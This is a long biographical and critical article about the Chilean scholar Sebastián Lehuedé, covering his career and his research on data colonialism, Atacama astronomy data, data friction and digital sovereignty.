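# Sebastián Lehuedé: his career and his research on data, AI and the environment

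## Education, academic posts and the ideas he started from

Sebastián Lehuedé is a Chilean scholar of digital technology and Lecturer in Ethics, AI and Society at King's College London. He studies the power relations behind data and artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in Latin America, including who collects the data, who profits from it, and which communities lose land or water as a result. He is known mainly for two projects. One began as his doctoral thesis and examined who controls the data that international observatories produce in Chile's Atacama Desert. The other connects AI with environmental justice and has involved work with communities in Chile and Colombia, some of which oppose a data centre or the extraction of lithium, a metal used in rechargeable batteries.

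King's College London, in its profile *Dr Sebastián Lehuedé*, places his work in critical data studies and critical AI studies. Researchers in these fields treat data and AI as products of particular institutions and interests, and ask whom a system serves as well as whether it works. Lehuedé's methods include ethnography, which involves spending time with the people he writes about. Much of his theory comes from decolonial thought, a largely Latin American body of writing on the legacy of European colonial rule.

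### Chile and the London School of Economics

Lehuedé is from Santiago and grew up in the years after Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship (1973–1990). In his doctoral thesis, *Governing Data in Modernity/Coloniality* (2021), he writes that he constantly heard at the time that Chile stood apart from its neighbours' troubles. He argues instead that Chile, like much of the region, depends on exporting raw materials and has subordinated its Indigenous peoples.

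Lehuedé briefly mentions his background at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile in the acknowledgements of his thesis, where he thanks two members of its Faculty of Communications, Eduardo Arriagada and Francisco Fernández, among the people who encouraged him to begin a doctorate. His profiles at King's, Cambridge and the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) list no degree before the PhD. LSE's alumni profile, *Dr Sebastián Lehuedé*, records an undated research fellowship at Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that works across Latin America.

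Lehuedé took a PhD in Data, Networks and Society in the LSE's Department of Media and Communications, submitting his thesis in July 2021. Becas Chile, a state scholarship programme, funded him with an award from 2017. He was uneasy about the money. He wrote that critics had accused the programme of favouring a small elite, and that it mainly benefited universities in the Global North. The money also came from the same state that had tried to destroy Indigenous ways of life.

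Alison Powell and Nick Couldry supervised Lehuedé's thesis. During that time, Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias published *The Costs of Connection* (2019), a book on data colonialism. Couldry also introduced Lehuedé to researchers and activists who helped him see the thesis as part of a wider effort. Lehuedé worked as a research assistant on VIRT-EU, a European Union project on the ethics of the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection). For his fieldwork, he spent December 2018 to May 2019 in the Santiago office of the Chilean Virtual Observatory, a small team that archives telescope data. After mass protests against inequality broke out across Chile in October 2019, he wrote about them for an LSE blog, alongside the uprisings in Hong Kong and Lebanon.

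In 2022 the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) gave the thesis its Best Dissertation Award. The award committee praised Lehuedé for combining discourse theory with sociology and anthropology, and for showing the limits of two "Eurocentric" concepts: open data, which anyone may use, and data sovereignty, under which a state or community controls its data (AoIR, 2022).

### Cambridge and Harvard

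Lehuedé was a Postdoctoral Scholar at the University of Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights (CGHR) from 2021 to 2023. He also had an honorary role at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. King's College London calls him a fellow of that centre, as does CGHR in its profile *Dr Sebastián Lehuedé*, but the centre itself listed him as an affiliate. According to CGHR, he also taught and supervised students from the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, politics and sociology.

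He designed and taught a course, Technology and Global Social Justice, in the Department of Politics and International Studies. CGHR reported that in autumn 2022 his postgraduates discussed algorithmic injustice and platform labour (work that people find through apps) from decolonial, feminist and Indigenous perspectives. In the same term he collected the AoIR prize in Dublin, and the journal *Tapuya* published "The Terrestrial Internet", a special volume he edited with Marcela Suárez of the Freie Universität Berlin.

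The Harvard fellowship grew out of his work at CGHR. Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights, now the Carr-Ryan Center, selected Lehuedé and CGHR's two co-directors, Ella McPherson and Sharath Srinivasan, as Technology and Human Rights Fellows. CGHR announced that they would hold the fellowship from September 2022 to June 2023 to work on a joint project, "Provocations for Human Rights Practitioners: Technology, Power and Voice". The project began from a practical dilemma for human rights workers, who have to keep up with the dangers of digital technology while using it every day. The three published the Provocations on Medium in 2023. King's College London dates Lehuedé's fellowship 2022–24, a year longer than CGHR announced.

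At CGHR he also convened *Declarations*, a student-run human rights podcast. He worked with a Cambridge research team on digital platforms for human rights, according to Ethical Consumer's speaker biography, *Sebastian Lehuede*. Outside the university he advised a member of Chile's constitutional assembly on digital rights and contributed to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy then in preparation. CGHR mentions both briefly and does not describe the advice, so it is hard to judge how the advice affected the assembly's work.

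His research changed subject in these years. LSE describes a project on the geopolitics of digital rights, in which he asked whether Latin American activists could address local needs while much of the funding and vocabulary came from the North. He worked on it with activists and hackers in Chile and Mexico. In 2022 he did fieldwork in Latin America with CGHR's support, and that April he helped organise an open workshop in Santiago with digital and environmental activists. His research on resistance to the environmental damage that AI causes came out of this fieldwork.

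From 2022 to 2024 he also belonged to Futures of Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a Chilean network of social scientists, humanities scholars and computing researchers who study how AI affects culture, society and the environment in Chile and Latin America. *Millennium Nucleus Futures of Artificial Intelligence Research, FAIR* (2023), a factsheet from Chile's national research agency (ANID), lists him as a junior researcher and Mejias as a senior one. Three Chilean universities sponsor FAIR, including the Pontifical Catholic University and the Federico Santa María Technical University, which housed the Chilean Virtual Observatory during his fieldwork.

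### King's College London

Lehuedé moved to the Department of Digital Humanities at King's in 2023 and was still a lecturer there in December 2026. He teaches and supervises students on degrees such as the BA in Digital Media and Culture and the MSc in Digital Economies, and designed the module Media, Technology and the Environment with Güneş Tavmen. He is a Fellow of Advance HE, a British professional body for university teaching. As Impact Co-Lead, he encourages colleagues to make their research useful outside academia and contributes to the department's submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research.

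King's College London lists him as a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, and of Tierra Común, a network of scholars and activists who oppose data colonialism. He remains a fellow of CGHR and the Minderoo Centre, and he co-founded the Digital X Climates research network at King's. He has spoken at UN agencies, including the trade and development body UNCTAD, and gave an interview to the podcast *The Good Robot* for its episode "Lithium Extraction in the Atacama with Sebastián Lehuedé". His short story "Minerals" appeared in a 2026 collection from Mattering Press.

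### Datafication, data governance, coloniality and data colonialism

*Datafication* is the growing conversion of things and events into digital data, such as a walk into a step count on a phone or a star's light into a file in an observatory's archive. Lehuedé takes the term from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's 2013 book on big data. He keeps their broad meaning, although much recent work deals only with personal data. The narrower meaning would exclude star catalogues, and therefore his entire case.

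Lehuedé is wary of the promises made about development. The World Economic Forum, for example, promoted "data-driven development" in 2015. On this view, poorer countries lack access to data and the skills to use it, and measures such as partnerships between governments and companies can help them develop. Lehuedé thinks that talk of such gaps leaves out the people who live next to data infrastructure and takes for granted a model of progress that someone else designed.

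*Data governance* means the rules, institutions and power relations that decide who produces, holds and uses data, and for what. Lehuedé starts from a 2020 definition by Micheli and colleagues, which centres on power relations among everyone affected and includes how the value of the data is shared. When an observatory opens its archive to the world, for example, an engineer might check the file formats and access rights. Someone following Lehuedé's approach would also ask which universities have the computers and staff to use the files, and who had a say in building the telescopes.

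Lehuedé had some reservations about the word "governance". In a 1989 report, the World Bank attributed Africa's supposed lack of development to a "crisis of governance", a phrase that reminds him of how European empires justified ruling distant lands. The term also suggests a state that regulates lightly and acts as a partner to various "stakeholders", an arrangement that has helped companies gain influence over public affairs. He kept the term because it allows researchers to look for power outside the state, as long as they don't treat the stakeholders as equals.

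*Coloniality* is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the hierarchy of power and knowledge that outlived formal colonial rule. Chile, for example, has been independent since 1818, but the old ranking of peoples survived. In 1881 the Chilean army took over Wallmapu, the Mapuche people's land in the south, which the Spanish empire had never managed to take. The hierarchy extends to knowledge too. Saying that Columbus "discovered" the Americas leaves out the experience of the people who already lived there. Decolonial writers therefore hold that political independence was not enough, and that whose knowledge counts must also change.

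A concept this broad is easy to apply mechanically. Lehuedé cites the Puerto Rican sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, who warns against assuming that whatever an Indigenous or Black person says is decolonial and whatever a European says is colonial. Lehuedé concludes that researchers have to examine the assumptions and practices in each case, including those of the people they feel closest to.

*Data colonialism* is Couldry and Mejias's thesis that taking data from human life resembles the historical taking of land and resources. For example, a social media company records its users' friendships and habits and earns money from the record. Other scholars had used the phrase as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias (2021) mean it literally in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. They argue that slavery and the plantation were central to the growth of industrial capitalism, not a primitive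 stage that it left behind. They reason that if the seizure of land made that economy possible, the large-scale extraction of data may be laying the foundations of another.

Couldry and Mejias distinguish this from a more modest claim, that the legacy of the old empires still shapes how capitalism develops. Their example is Free Basics, Facebook's programme of free but limited internet access in Africa and elsewhere. The modest claim is easier to accept. They report an objection from the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who warned in 2017 against treating every international power relation as neocolonial and against portraying formerly colonised countries as mere victims. Couldry and Mejias can draw on a substantial historical literature about cotton and slavery, but their step from land to data relies on a similarity between taking land and taking data, so a reader may accept the history and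 still regard "data colonialism" as a metaphor.

Lehuedé accepts that datafication is bound up with the colonial past. Couldry and Mejias write mainly about personal data, but he turned to scientific data because Latin American intellectuals have argued since at least the 1960s that coloniality took hold in science itself. He also shifted attention from the large technology companies to research groups and governments that have little data of their own. Paola Ricaurte had already pointed out in 2019 that local states and firms promote datafication too. Lehuedé wanted to know why people low in the data hierarchy might adopt the assumptions of those at the top when they could have challenged them.

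## Collective autonomy and Chile's astronomy data

In his doctoral thesis, Lehuedé examines what Chileans hoped to gain from the data from foreign-run observatories in the Atacama Desert, and whom they ignored in their plans.

### The observatories and their data

The Atacama is high, dry and far from city lights, so astronomers can see the sky unusually well there. In the early 1960s the Chilean state began trying to attract foreign observatories, which have since had diplomatic immunity and exemptions from tax, labour and environmental rules. When Lehuedé wrote, Chile had 19 large observatories open or under construction, most of them US or European. The country had about 70% of the world's ground-based astronomy infrastructure.

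Chilean astronomers receive 10% of the observing time in return, compared with 15% in Hawaii and 20% in Spain. Their field grew from 39 academics in 2005 to 163 in 2019. The benefits for people who live near the telescopes are less clear. The Paranal observatory has a swimming pool with tropical plants, while about 42% of the rural population in the same region has no regular access to water.

In 2017 a consultancy forecast that the observatories would produce 16.5 petabytes (about 16.5 million gigabytes) of data a year by 2021, a volume comparable to that of social media platforms. Some Chileans hoped the country could become "the Silicon Valley of data science".

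An obvious problem with this plan was that astronomy data, unlike the personal data social media companies collect, can't be used to sell advertising. The US computer scientist Jim Gray called it worthless. Supporters of the plan replied that people could learn data science on it and take their skills to other industries, since the data is plentiful, mostly open and free of privacy concerns. One astronomer's team was already working with a forestry company. In April 2019 the government launched the Data Observatory, a partnership between two ministries, Adolfo Ibáñez University and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services.

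### Collective autonomy

*Collective autonomy* is Lehuedé's framework for judging data governance by whether affected groups can set their own aims and ways of life. He built it from two bodies of thought that technology researchers had rarely combined.

Lehuedé draws partly on the thinking of Latin American autonomy movements, such as the Zapatistas in Mexico and Mapuche communities in Chile. The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar, on whom he relies most, describes autonomy as a community's ability to change its norms from within. An autonomous community can still adopt outside tools, as long as it decides whether and how to use them. In Oaxaca, Mexico, for example, Indigenous communities have developed their own telecommunications networks since 2013, after discussing them in community assemblies. Couldry and Mejias also defend autonomy against data colonialism, but they mean individual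 autonomy.

Escobar writes mainly about communities rooted in one place, but astronomers work in different cities and belong to several groups at once. Lehuedé therefore also drew on the post-Marxist political theory of Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who hold that conflict runs through all social life and that political identities are never fixed. He took from them the idea of a *subject position*, a role such as "employee" or "boss" that people can step into and that brings expectations about what they may do. This let him ask what role Chilean astronomers were adopting towards the observatories, and who disagreed with it.

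Lehuedé developed the framework because he found the two usual approaches insufficient. Supporters of *openness* argue that sharing data freely makes research more productive, fairer and easier to check. Lehuedé objects that groups with better computers and more staff gain most from open data, and that opening a dataset doesn't change what its producers chose to record.

Supporters of *sovereignty* want states to control the data within their borders, an idea that spread after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies in 2013. Lehuedé accepts that this idea challenges US dominance. But Latin American states have themselves seized Indigenous land, so giving them more control over data may only change who is in charge.

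A supporter of openness might be satisfied if a student in Santiago could download files from an observatory's online archive, and a supporter of sovereignty might be satisfied if a server in Chile held a copy. Collective autonomy would also require the consent of the people living beside the telescope.

### How a laboratory study grew

Lehuedé originally planned to watch scientists and engineers work with astronomy data. He helped with the website of his host, the Chilean Virtual Observatory (ChiVO), but only three people worked there regularly, and only one of them came in more than two days a week. Officials and companies were also making plans for the data, so he widened the study to include them.

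The Lickan Antay, the Indigenous people of the Atacama, came into the study almost by accident. Lehuedé knew that they had protested when the state granted a mountain to an observatory, but he could find little reliable information about the dispute, so he interviewed one member of the community for background. The meeting changed how he understood the subject, because the activists connected data with land, extraction and the design of infrastructure. He had not expected this from the academic literature on data governance, and he treats the need to widen the study as a finding.

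He interviewed 34 people. Sixteen worked in academia, eight in the public sector, five in the private sector, four in activist groups and one at an observatory. Astronomers (12) and engineers (8) were the largest groups by background, and three people had a background in Indigenous activism. He also covered five events, one of them only through a video recording, and studied policy documents and the records of environmental disputes.

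Lehuedé analysed the words people used to justify their choices and the money, cables and machines that limited those choices. He organised the results around three words: collaboration in research, extractivism in the economy, and territory in conflicts over land.

### Collaboration and epistemic obedience

Chilean astronomers were worried about losing their guaranteed 10% of observing time. At most telescopes, an astronomer applies for observing time and then has the data to themselves for between three and eighteen months. A survey telescope, such as the one at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, then under construction in Chile, scans the sky on a fixed programme and sends the results to all its partners at once, so a guaranteed share of observing time is worth little.

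Several people told Lehuedé that Chile had to change its attitude. It had behaved like a landowner collecting rent, they said, and should become a collaborator with something to offer. Lehuedé thinks that this new role encouraged *epistemic obedience*, which means accepting a research agenda and ways of knowing set elsewhere without questioning them. He found four forms of it:

- People described the observatories as data factories that care only about productivity, which made it seem pointless to ask about their interests or research agendas.
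- They tried hard to understand the observatories but freely criticised other Chilean projects. A national survey of astronomers' priorities, proposed in 2012, still had no funding in 2019.
- They chose words such as "collaboration" that hid inequalities between the partners.
- They concentrated on reusing existing data and paid less attention to building instruments that could answer their own questions.

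The clearest example of inequalities being hidden is ChiVO, which wanted to archive data from the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), an observatory with 66 radio antennas. ALMA's Santiago office was less than 10 kilometres away, but ChiVO's internet connection was too slow to transfer the data. In 2017 its system administrator, an undergraduate called Camilo Núñez, carried the data across the city by underground, on hard drives in a 90-litre backpack.

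ChiVO stored the data in a new data centre that resulted from a 2015 agreement between its university, a Chinese astronomy centre in Chile and the Chinese company Huawei. ChiVO's director, Mauricio Solar, publicly called the data centre a donation. In February 2019 Lehuedé used the same word in a text he was drafting for ChiVO, and a team member asked him to replace it with *trabajo conjunto* (joint work).

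The change matters to Lehuedé because a donation has a giver and a receiver, so readers may wonder what the giver wants, or whether the team will come to depend on the gift. "Joint work" suggests that both sides contribute and benefit equally, so these questions are less likely to come up.

One edited word is weak evidence for this, and Lehuedé admits he did not fully see the edit's significance at the time. "Joint work" may also have been a fair description. ChiVO's staff had to keep the data centre running, and when its fans failed and it flooded, they cleared the water with brooms and a bucket.

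Lehuedé turned this part of the thesis into a journal article, *The coloniality of collaboration* (2023). In it, he warns that more emphasis on collaboration may reproduce global hierarchies as research comes to depend on large datasets. The abstract, as reposted on the website The Living Library, lists only three sources of obedience and omits the hiding of inequalities.

### Escaping extractivism with data

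*Extractivism* is an economy built on exporting natural resources with little local processing. Copper made up around 40% of Chile's exports in 2018, and the unrefined share had grown since 1990. Many of the people Lehuedé interviewed hoped that astronomy data would help Chile escape this pattern, though they disagreed about what the pattern was.

Some saw the export of the data itself as extractivism. Most of ALMA's data goes to centres in Germany, the United States and Japan for classification and archiving, which reminded them of Chile's exports of unprocessed copper. They proposed building more data centres in Chile. Others blamed Chilean companies for failing to innovate. Aisén Etcheverry, the head of the Data Observatory, hoped that free trade and fast cables would let Chile export specialised knowledge alongside its copper, wine and grapes.

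Lickan Antay activists had a different complaint. Sergio Cubillos, president of the Council of Atacameño Peoples, said that ALMA did not literally extract anything, but that it occupied the territory, produced knowledge there and left none of it for the people nearby. In April 2019 Chile's Senate gave ALMA a medal for its part in the first picture of a black hole. According to Cubillos, people in San Pedro, the largest town near the observatory, had no idea this had happened. ALMA funds local projects, but the activists also wanted a conversation.

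Lehuedé argues that the official plans repeated extractivism because the planners treated it as a technical or business problem. Few of them asked who benefits from the international division of labour, or what happens to the communities where the work takes place. They also took most of their early advice from abroad. In 2017 the government invited 12 people to discuss for three days what Chile could do with the data. All 12 were men working for organisations in Europe, the United States or Australia.

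The Data Observatory was less open to local groups. Its first project was a Chilean centre for ALMA data. ChiVO had years of experience in this area, but the Data Observatory had no detailed plan for involving it. The council of Chilean university rectors complained publicly about the lack of local participation. The economy minister replied that more than 400 Chilean and foreign experts had taken part, and the Data Observatory's staff said they would widen their alliances later.

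Lehuedé makes a good case that the planning was exclusive, but his comparison with mining is weaker. Exported copper does not return to Chile, whereas ALMA sends processed data back to Santiago, and astronomers anywhere can eventually download it. Cubillos's definition avoids this problem because it concerns how an institution treats its neighbours, but it is so broad that it could cover almost any organisation that ignores the place where it works.

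### Two views of territory

The disagreement about extractivism was partly about land. Lehuedé found that officials and companies tended to see territory as an asset, a set of unusual features that might attract investors. Under the Natural Laboratories policy, officials looked for other places and conditions that could bring in foreign science as the Atacama's skies had. A book on the policy maps ten such places and conditions, including earthquakes and access to the Antarctic.

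Datagonia was a similar plan by Grupo Datco, an Argentine technology company, to build a group of data centres in Chilean Patagonia, where the cold would reduce the energy needed for cooling. The company expected the observatories to be important customers. It presented the project as ecological and built a prototype near the city of Osorno, with walls of local volcanic rock and cooling from local water. Its manager in Chile, Yessika Salazar, called these conditions a "country differentiator". Lehuedé acknowledges that the company took the environment into account, but he thinks it still valued the land for its usefulness to clients. He also asks whether it would be greener not to build the data centres at all.

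The Lickan Antay activists described territory as a web of relations. In a 2019 statement, the Council of Atacameño Peoples called it an indivisible whole that includes the sky, the earth, water and heritage. On this view, setting aside one mountain for science affects everything that depends on it, including the community.

These two views conflicted in the early 2000s, when the state granted ALMA a fifty-year concession on Chajnantor, a mountain that the Lickan Antay consider ancestral land. Activists protested and blocked a road. Wilfredo Cruz, who led the negotiations for the Council, recalled the state arguing that the project would help more than 5,000 people, while the community had only 400 or 500. He answered that the Lickan Antay had cared for the ecosystem for thousands of years. The Council eventually accepted the project in exchange for compensation.

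A second dispute began in 2016 over ALMA's plan for new underground gas pipelines. Environmental experts visited the area three times and found no significant problem. Elders from the village of Toconao then walked over the same ground and spotted the burrows of the chululo, a small rodent that rarely comes to the surface. The area had 22 colonies. A committee of ministers approved the project in 2018 and let ALMA leave its old pipes in the ground, but required it to protect the animals.

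Leticia González Silvestre, a former head of the Council, said that younger people like herself could not have found the burrows either. The elders could, because they had crossed the desert on foot before there were roads. Lehuedé concludes that the elders and the consultants knew the land in different ways and had different ideas of what it is.

*Territories of data* (Lehuedé, 2022), published in the journal *Tapuya*, developed this contrast. Lehuedé used political ontology, an approach that treats some environmental conflicts as disputes about what exists as well as who should have it. Chajnantor fits this well because the two sides disagreed about what a mountain is. The chululos are a less convincing example, since the consultants missed some burrows that better fieldwork would have found, and an ordinary ecologist would have cared about them too.

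### How far the argument holds

Collaboration may have been a sensible choice for a team like ChiVO, which had few staff, a slow connection and no telescope. Through its partnerships it obtained ALMA's data, a large data centre and membership of the international body that sets standards for astronomy archives. Lehuedé recognises that collaboration had practical advantages for Chilean astronomers, who could benefit from the telescopes in their country without damaging its reputation as a host.

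He argues that this meant losing control over research. Mónica Rubio, an astronomer at the University of Chile, agreed, telling him that people who don't build instruments can only do the science that someone else's instruments allow. This is plausible, but in his chapter on research he does not identify a study that Chilean astronomers wanted to do and had to give up. Nor could he compare their work with an agreed list of local priorities, because the national survey had not taken place. He shows convincingly that few people were asking whose agenda they were following, but it is less certain that they would have chosen a different one.

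The interviews also can't show how common each opinion was, because Lehuedé selected people who worked with astronomy data, wanted to work with it, or were affected by it. This is a good way to discover the range of opinions in a small field, and he reached all the groups active in the debate. But almost 30,000 people in Chile identify as Lickan Antay, and he spoke to a handful of activists from the Council, so other Lickan Antay may not share their view of territory.

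He also left out the observatories' staff, apart from ALMA's head of computing, after two pilot interviews suggested that staff had thought little about uses of the data outside astronomy. He therefore has much less evidence of the observatories' aims than of what Chileans believed those aims were. His base at ChiVO may have made him more sympathetic to its complaints, and he acknowledges that it influenced his analysis. The Data Observatory had only just opened when he left, so he could judge only its plans.

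Lehuedé presents the 2023 article as a study of data colonialism, a disputed concept. Critics object that colonial conquest involved killing, slavery and the seizure of land, and that collecting data is not comparable. Couldry and Mejias reply in *The Costs of Connection* that they are comparing the function of colonialism, not its form. They say the methods and the level of violence differ, but in both cases powerful groups take resources on a huge scale and profit from them.

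This reply works better for personal data than for astronomy. Telescopes record stars, and copying the data does not take the stars away from anyone in Chile. Lehuedé's case better supports the modest claim that old colonial hierarchies still influence who builds the telescopes and whom the state consults. It also partly answers Casilli's worry about treating formerly colonised countries as mere victims, since the Chilean astronomers and officials in the thesis make their own choices, some at the expense of other Chileans.

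Since the 1960s, the Chilean state has given European and US organisations 1,720 square kilometres of land for their observatories, including ancestral Indigenous territory. This part of Lehuedé's argument does not depend on comparing land with data.

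## Data friction, digital sovereignty and the ethics of technology research

Lehuedé's thesis dealt largely with people who had little say over a technology. In the same years, he worked on the European project VIRT-EU, where he studied people who build technology.

### Ethics in European start-ups

VIRT-EU ran from January 2017 to December 2019 and received about €2 million from the EU, according to *Virt-EU*, a page by Nexa, a Turin research centre that took part. Irina Shklovski of the University of Copenhagen led the project. In *The ethics of designing smart devices*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, she explains that technology had plenty of ethical principles but few practical methods for following them. Lehuedé belonged to the LSE group, with Alison Powell and Funda Ustek-Spilda.

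The team first looked at how developers of connected devices talked about the future. Some expected the technology to mature and solve its own privacy problems. Others wanted more regulation, although they thought the law would always lag behind. A third group counted on conscientious developers and consumers, but admitted that a subcontractor or a new start-up could do little to challenge the companies it depended on. *Peril v. Promise* (Ustek-Spilda, Shklovski and colleagues, 2019) points out that each of these views lets developers put off ethical decisions and leave them to someone else.

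The longer paper on this research, *Addressing ethical gaps in 'Technology for Good'* (2022), is about technology products with a social purpose. Powell, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues drew on interviews, events and workshops between 2017 and 2020 in cities including London, Amsterdam, Copenhagen and Belgrade. They found three gaps between the good that people in this sector intended and what they could do.

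One gap comes from treating ethics as the virtue of an individual person or company. An interface designer told the researchers that designers who wanted to respect users were "interrupted" by marketing managers, who wanted more data and sales. At a London-style start-up accelerator, which trains new companies, a presenter listed principles such as generosity and diversity, then said that companies without principles could "fake the ones here".

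Another gap comes from assuming that people are free to act on their values. Women founders debated whether to hide a pregnancy or their childcare duties from investors. Some founders had gone two years without pay, which colleagues celebrated as dedication, although only people with other money can afford it. Hiring people to raise ethical problems also achieves little if they can't do so safely. Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after co-writing a paper on the environmental cost and biases of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she called it an unfair dismissal.

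The remaining gap is between a good intention and its later effects. One participant wanted software to order tree planting automatically when its energy use reached a certain level. The authors object that this treats ethics as a decision a company makes once and never revisits, even though the effects of software keep changing.

They propose adding care and capabilities to the usual questions about virtue and consequences. *Care*, in the definition they take from the political theorist Joan Tronto, is the work of maintaining and repairing the world so that people can live well in it. This definition draws attention to people whom technology companies rely on but rarely mention, such as office cleaners and the workers in India who help train driverless cars. *Capabilities*, a term from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, are what a person can really do in their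 circumstances. In the interface designer's case, virtue depends on whether the designer wants to respect users. Under a capabilities approach, it also matters whether the designer could refuse the marketing manager and keep the job.

The paper's diagnosis is more convincing than its remedy. It traces the problem to investors and competition but doesn't show how a start-up that needs investors could take more care. It also doesn't compare these start-ups with ordinary ones, so some of the problems may have little to do with "technology for good". VIRT-EU aimed its own tools mostly at developers. The project's report for 2018–19, CORDIS's *Values and ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in EUrope*, describes an assessment of privacy, ethical and social effects that developers could apply to their own work, but names no product that a company changed as a result.

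Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they contributed to this. They often opened conversations by asking about ethical problems, which encouraged people to present ordinary business decisions as ethical ones in retrospect.

### Data friction as a normal condition

*Data friction* refers to the obstacles, costs and conflicts that arise when data move between people, machines or institutions. The idea comes from Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, who also wrote about "science friction" with colleagues. *Data Friction*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, sums up science friction as the point that researchers have to explain and reshape scientific datasets before they can be merged. One example of data friction is the slow connection that led the Chilean Virtual Observatory to carry its data across Santiago by hand.

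Friction can also be political. *The politics of data friction* (2017) covers culture and regulation as well as infrastructure, and concludes that friction is sometimes worth encouraging. For example, patients may welcome the friction created by a privacy law that stops a hospital from selling their records.

In *When friction becomes the norm*, Lehuedé (2022) argues that the ideal of data flowing freely around the world is in crisis because more and more governments and groups want control over data. He calls the result "planetary data turbulence", in which disagreement about producing and moving data is normal. In his view, earlier work on friction concentrated on science, technology and material things. He adds two ideas from Laclau and Mouffe, whose political theory he had used in his thesis. *Antagonism* is conflict between groups that see each other as an obstacle to what they want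 to be, and *discourse* is the way people give meaning to things, including the words they fight over.

This changes which solutions can work. Engineers can agree on a common format when two archives use different ones, but a faster cable won't help when a government blocks a transfer because it fears foreign surveillance, and it may increase that fear.

His example is digital sovereignty, the claim of a state, community or people to control its own data, technology and infrastructure. This claim takes different forms around the world, and Lehuedé had sketched some of this history in his thesis. China and Russia strengthened national control over data infrastructure, in opposition to the "internet freedom" that the United States promoted. In Germany, the argument focused more on industry. Social movements and Indigenous groups also took up the term and gave it meanings that had little to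 do with the state.

The idea's weakness is that it explains almost any dispute. Even if conflict is normal, researchers still need a way to tell whether it is getting worse and which disputes a technical fix could settle. Material details also matter. *The Sociotechnical Politics of Digital Sovereignty* (Fratini, 2025) studies Threema, a Swiss messaging app, and finds that everyday technologies can serve political purposes usually associated with laws and borders. This finding fits Lehuedé's argument only if studying discourse supplements the study of machines and contracts rather than replacing it.

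### Who gains from digital sovereignty

In the thesis, Lehuedé objected that sovereignty may only change who is in charge. He drew on the Argentine scholar Walter Mignolo's distinction between the content of a conversation and its terms. A new holder of power changes the content, but the terms stay the same if the new holder uses that power in the same way.

Lehuedé, in *An alternative planetary future?* (2024), turned this into a test. He examined what the Chinese state, the European Union and Latin American civil society say about sovereignty and what they have done about it. The article covers three frameworks, whose names overlap in practice:

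- *Cyber sovereignty*, a term closely associated with the Chinese government, is the claim that each state should govern the internet within its borders.
- *Technology sovereignty* is the ability to develop or choose important technologies without depending on outsiders. Both EU politicians and Latin American activists have used the term, with different aims.
- *Data sovereignty* is control over where data is stored and who may use it. European industrial projects have adopted this language, and so have Indigenous movements.

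Lehuedé asked whether these frameworks would change the technological order or only who benefits from it. He judged them against Mignolo's "decolonial option", which favours a future with many centres of power, a non-capitalist economy, and a relationship with nature that does not put humans above everything else.

Suppose a government requires companies to store its citizens' data within the country, and a local company takes business from a US one. This spreads power over more countries, but the local company may sell advertising just as its rival did, and its data centre may need as much water. By Lehuedé's test, the law would improve international politics somewhat but do little for the economy or the environment.

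He found that the real frameworks likewise matched the decolonial option to some degree in international politics, but less in the world economy and the environment. He also found that the Chinese and EU versions could worsen coloniality in some areas. He considered the Latin American civil society version promising because it was a grassroots attempt to take over the idea and live peacefully with the environment, but he thought it needed more development.

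There is still a strong case for state sovereignty. A community can run a local telephone network, but it can't pay for a search engine, a global cloud service or a large AI model. If states stay out, US and Chinese companies will probably own these technologies. States can raise the money and pass binding laws, and in a democracy voters can remove the people in charge. The European University Institute's *Digital Sovereignty*, a blog post on Latin America, adds that people in developing countries suffer most from the lack of digital sovereignty.

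Some supporters of this view want public alternatives to Silicon Valley rather than national copies of it. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, defines digital sovereignty as democratic control of essential technologies by states and their people, and calls for public digital infrastructure that stays within the planet's ecological limits. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* proposes international public institutions, independent of any one government, that would run search engines and AI models as shared resources. Civil society would be represented in them alongside states. The high cost and ecological footprint of these technologies are part of the argument for involving states.

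Such plans come much closer to meeting Lehuedé's test than a law on where companies store data. His criticism is therefore stronger against existing Chinese and EU policies than against state involvement in general. Some Latin American critics would still object to the word "sovereignty". A researcher who coordinates a feminist AI network in the region said in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026) that sovereignty has always meant a ruler's power to impose authority on a territory. That is a serious worry in Chile, given how the state treated Indigenous land, but it leaves open who else would pay for the infrastructure.

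The test is also too demanding to help much in choosing between two imperfect policies, because hardly any government policy will produce an economy without capitalism. It may also be biased towards civil society, whose proposals have had fewer chances to go wrong than the state's.

### When research extracts knowledge

In the thesis, Lehuedé also asked whether his own degree depended on extracting Indigenous knowledge. While writing his methods chapter, he attended an online conference about science in Chile. A Mapuche participant complained of "cultural extractivism", saying that people with doctorates took knowledge from Indigenous peoples, published it abroad and never named the women they had learned it from. Lehuedé realised that he was about to earn a degree from a prestigious British university by "processing" interviews with Lickan Antay activists. He quotes the Mapuche participant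 at length but does not name them in the passage.

He connected the complaint with the work of Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, an Aymara thinker from Bolivia. She argues that some decolonial academics have built careers in the Global North on ideas from Latin American struggles, and compares those ideas to raw materials that leave a country and come back as a finished product. She gives the example of a Bolivian author who cited established academics such as Mignolo when writing about communal systems, but left out the Indigenous movements in Bolivia where the idea began. She also criticises Quijano, whose concept of coloniality is central to the thesis. Lehuedé agreed that Quijano had failed to recognise the work of Indigenous and Black women.

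*The Double Helix of Data Extraction* (2024) develops this into a criticism of Lehuedé's own field. In *mainstream* extraction, companies, states and scientific organisations take data for profit, prestige or control. In *critical* extraction, researchers use the ideas and experience of a group that resists this, without engaging with its struggle. The two can reinforce each other, like the strands of DNA. For example, a community loses something to an observatory, and then a researcher builds a reputation on its complaints while its situation stays the same.

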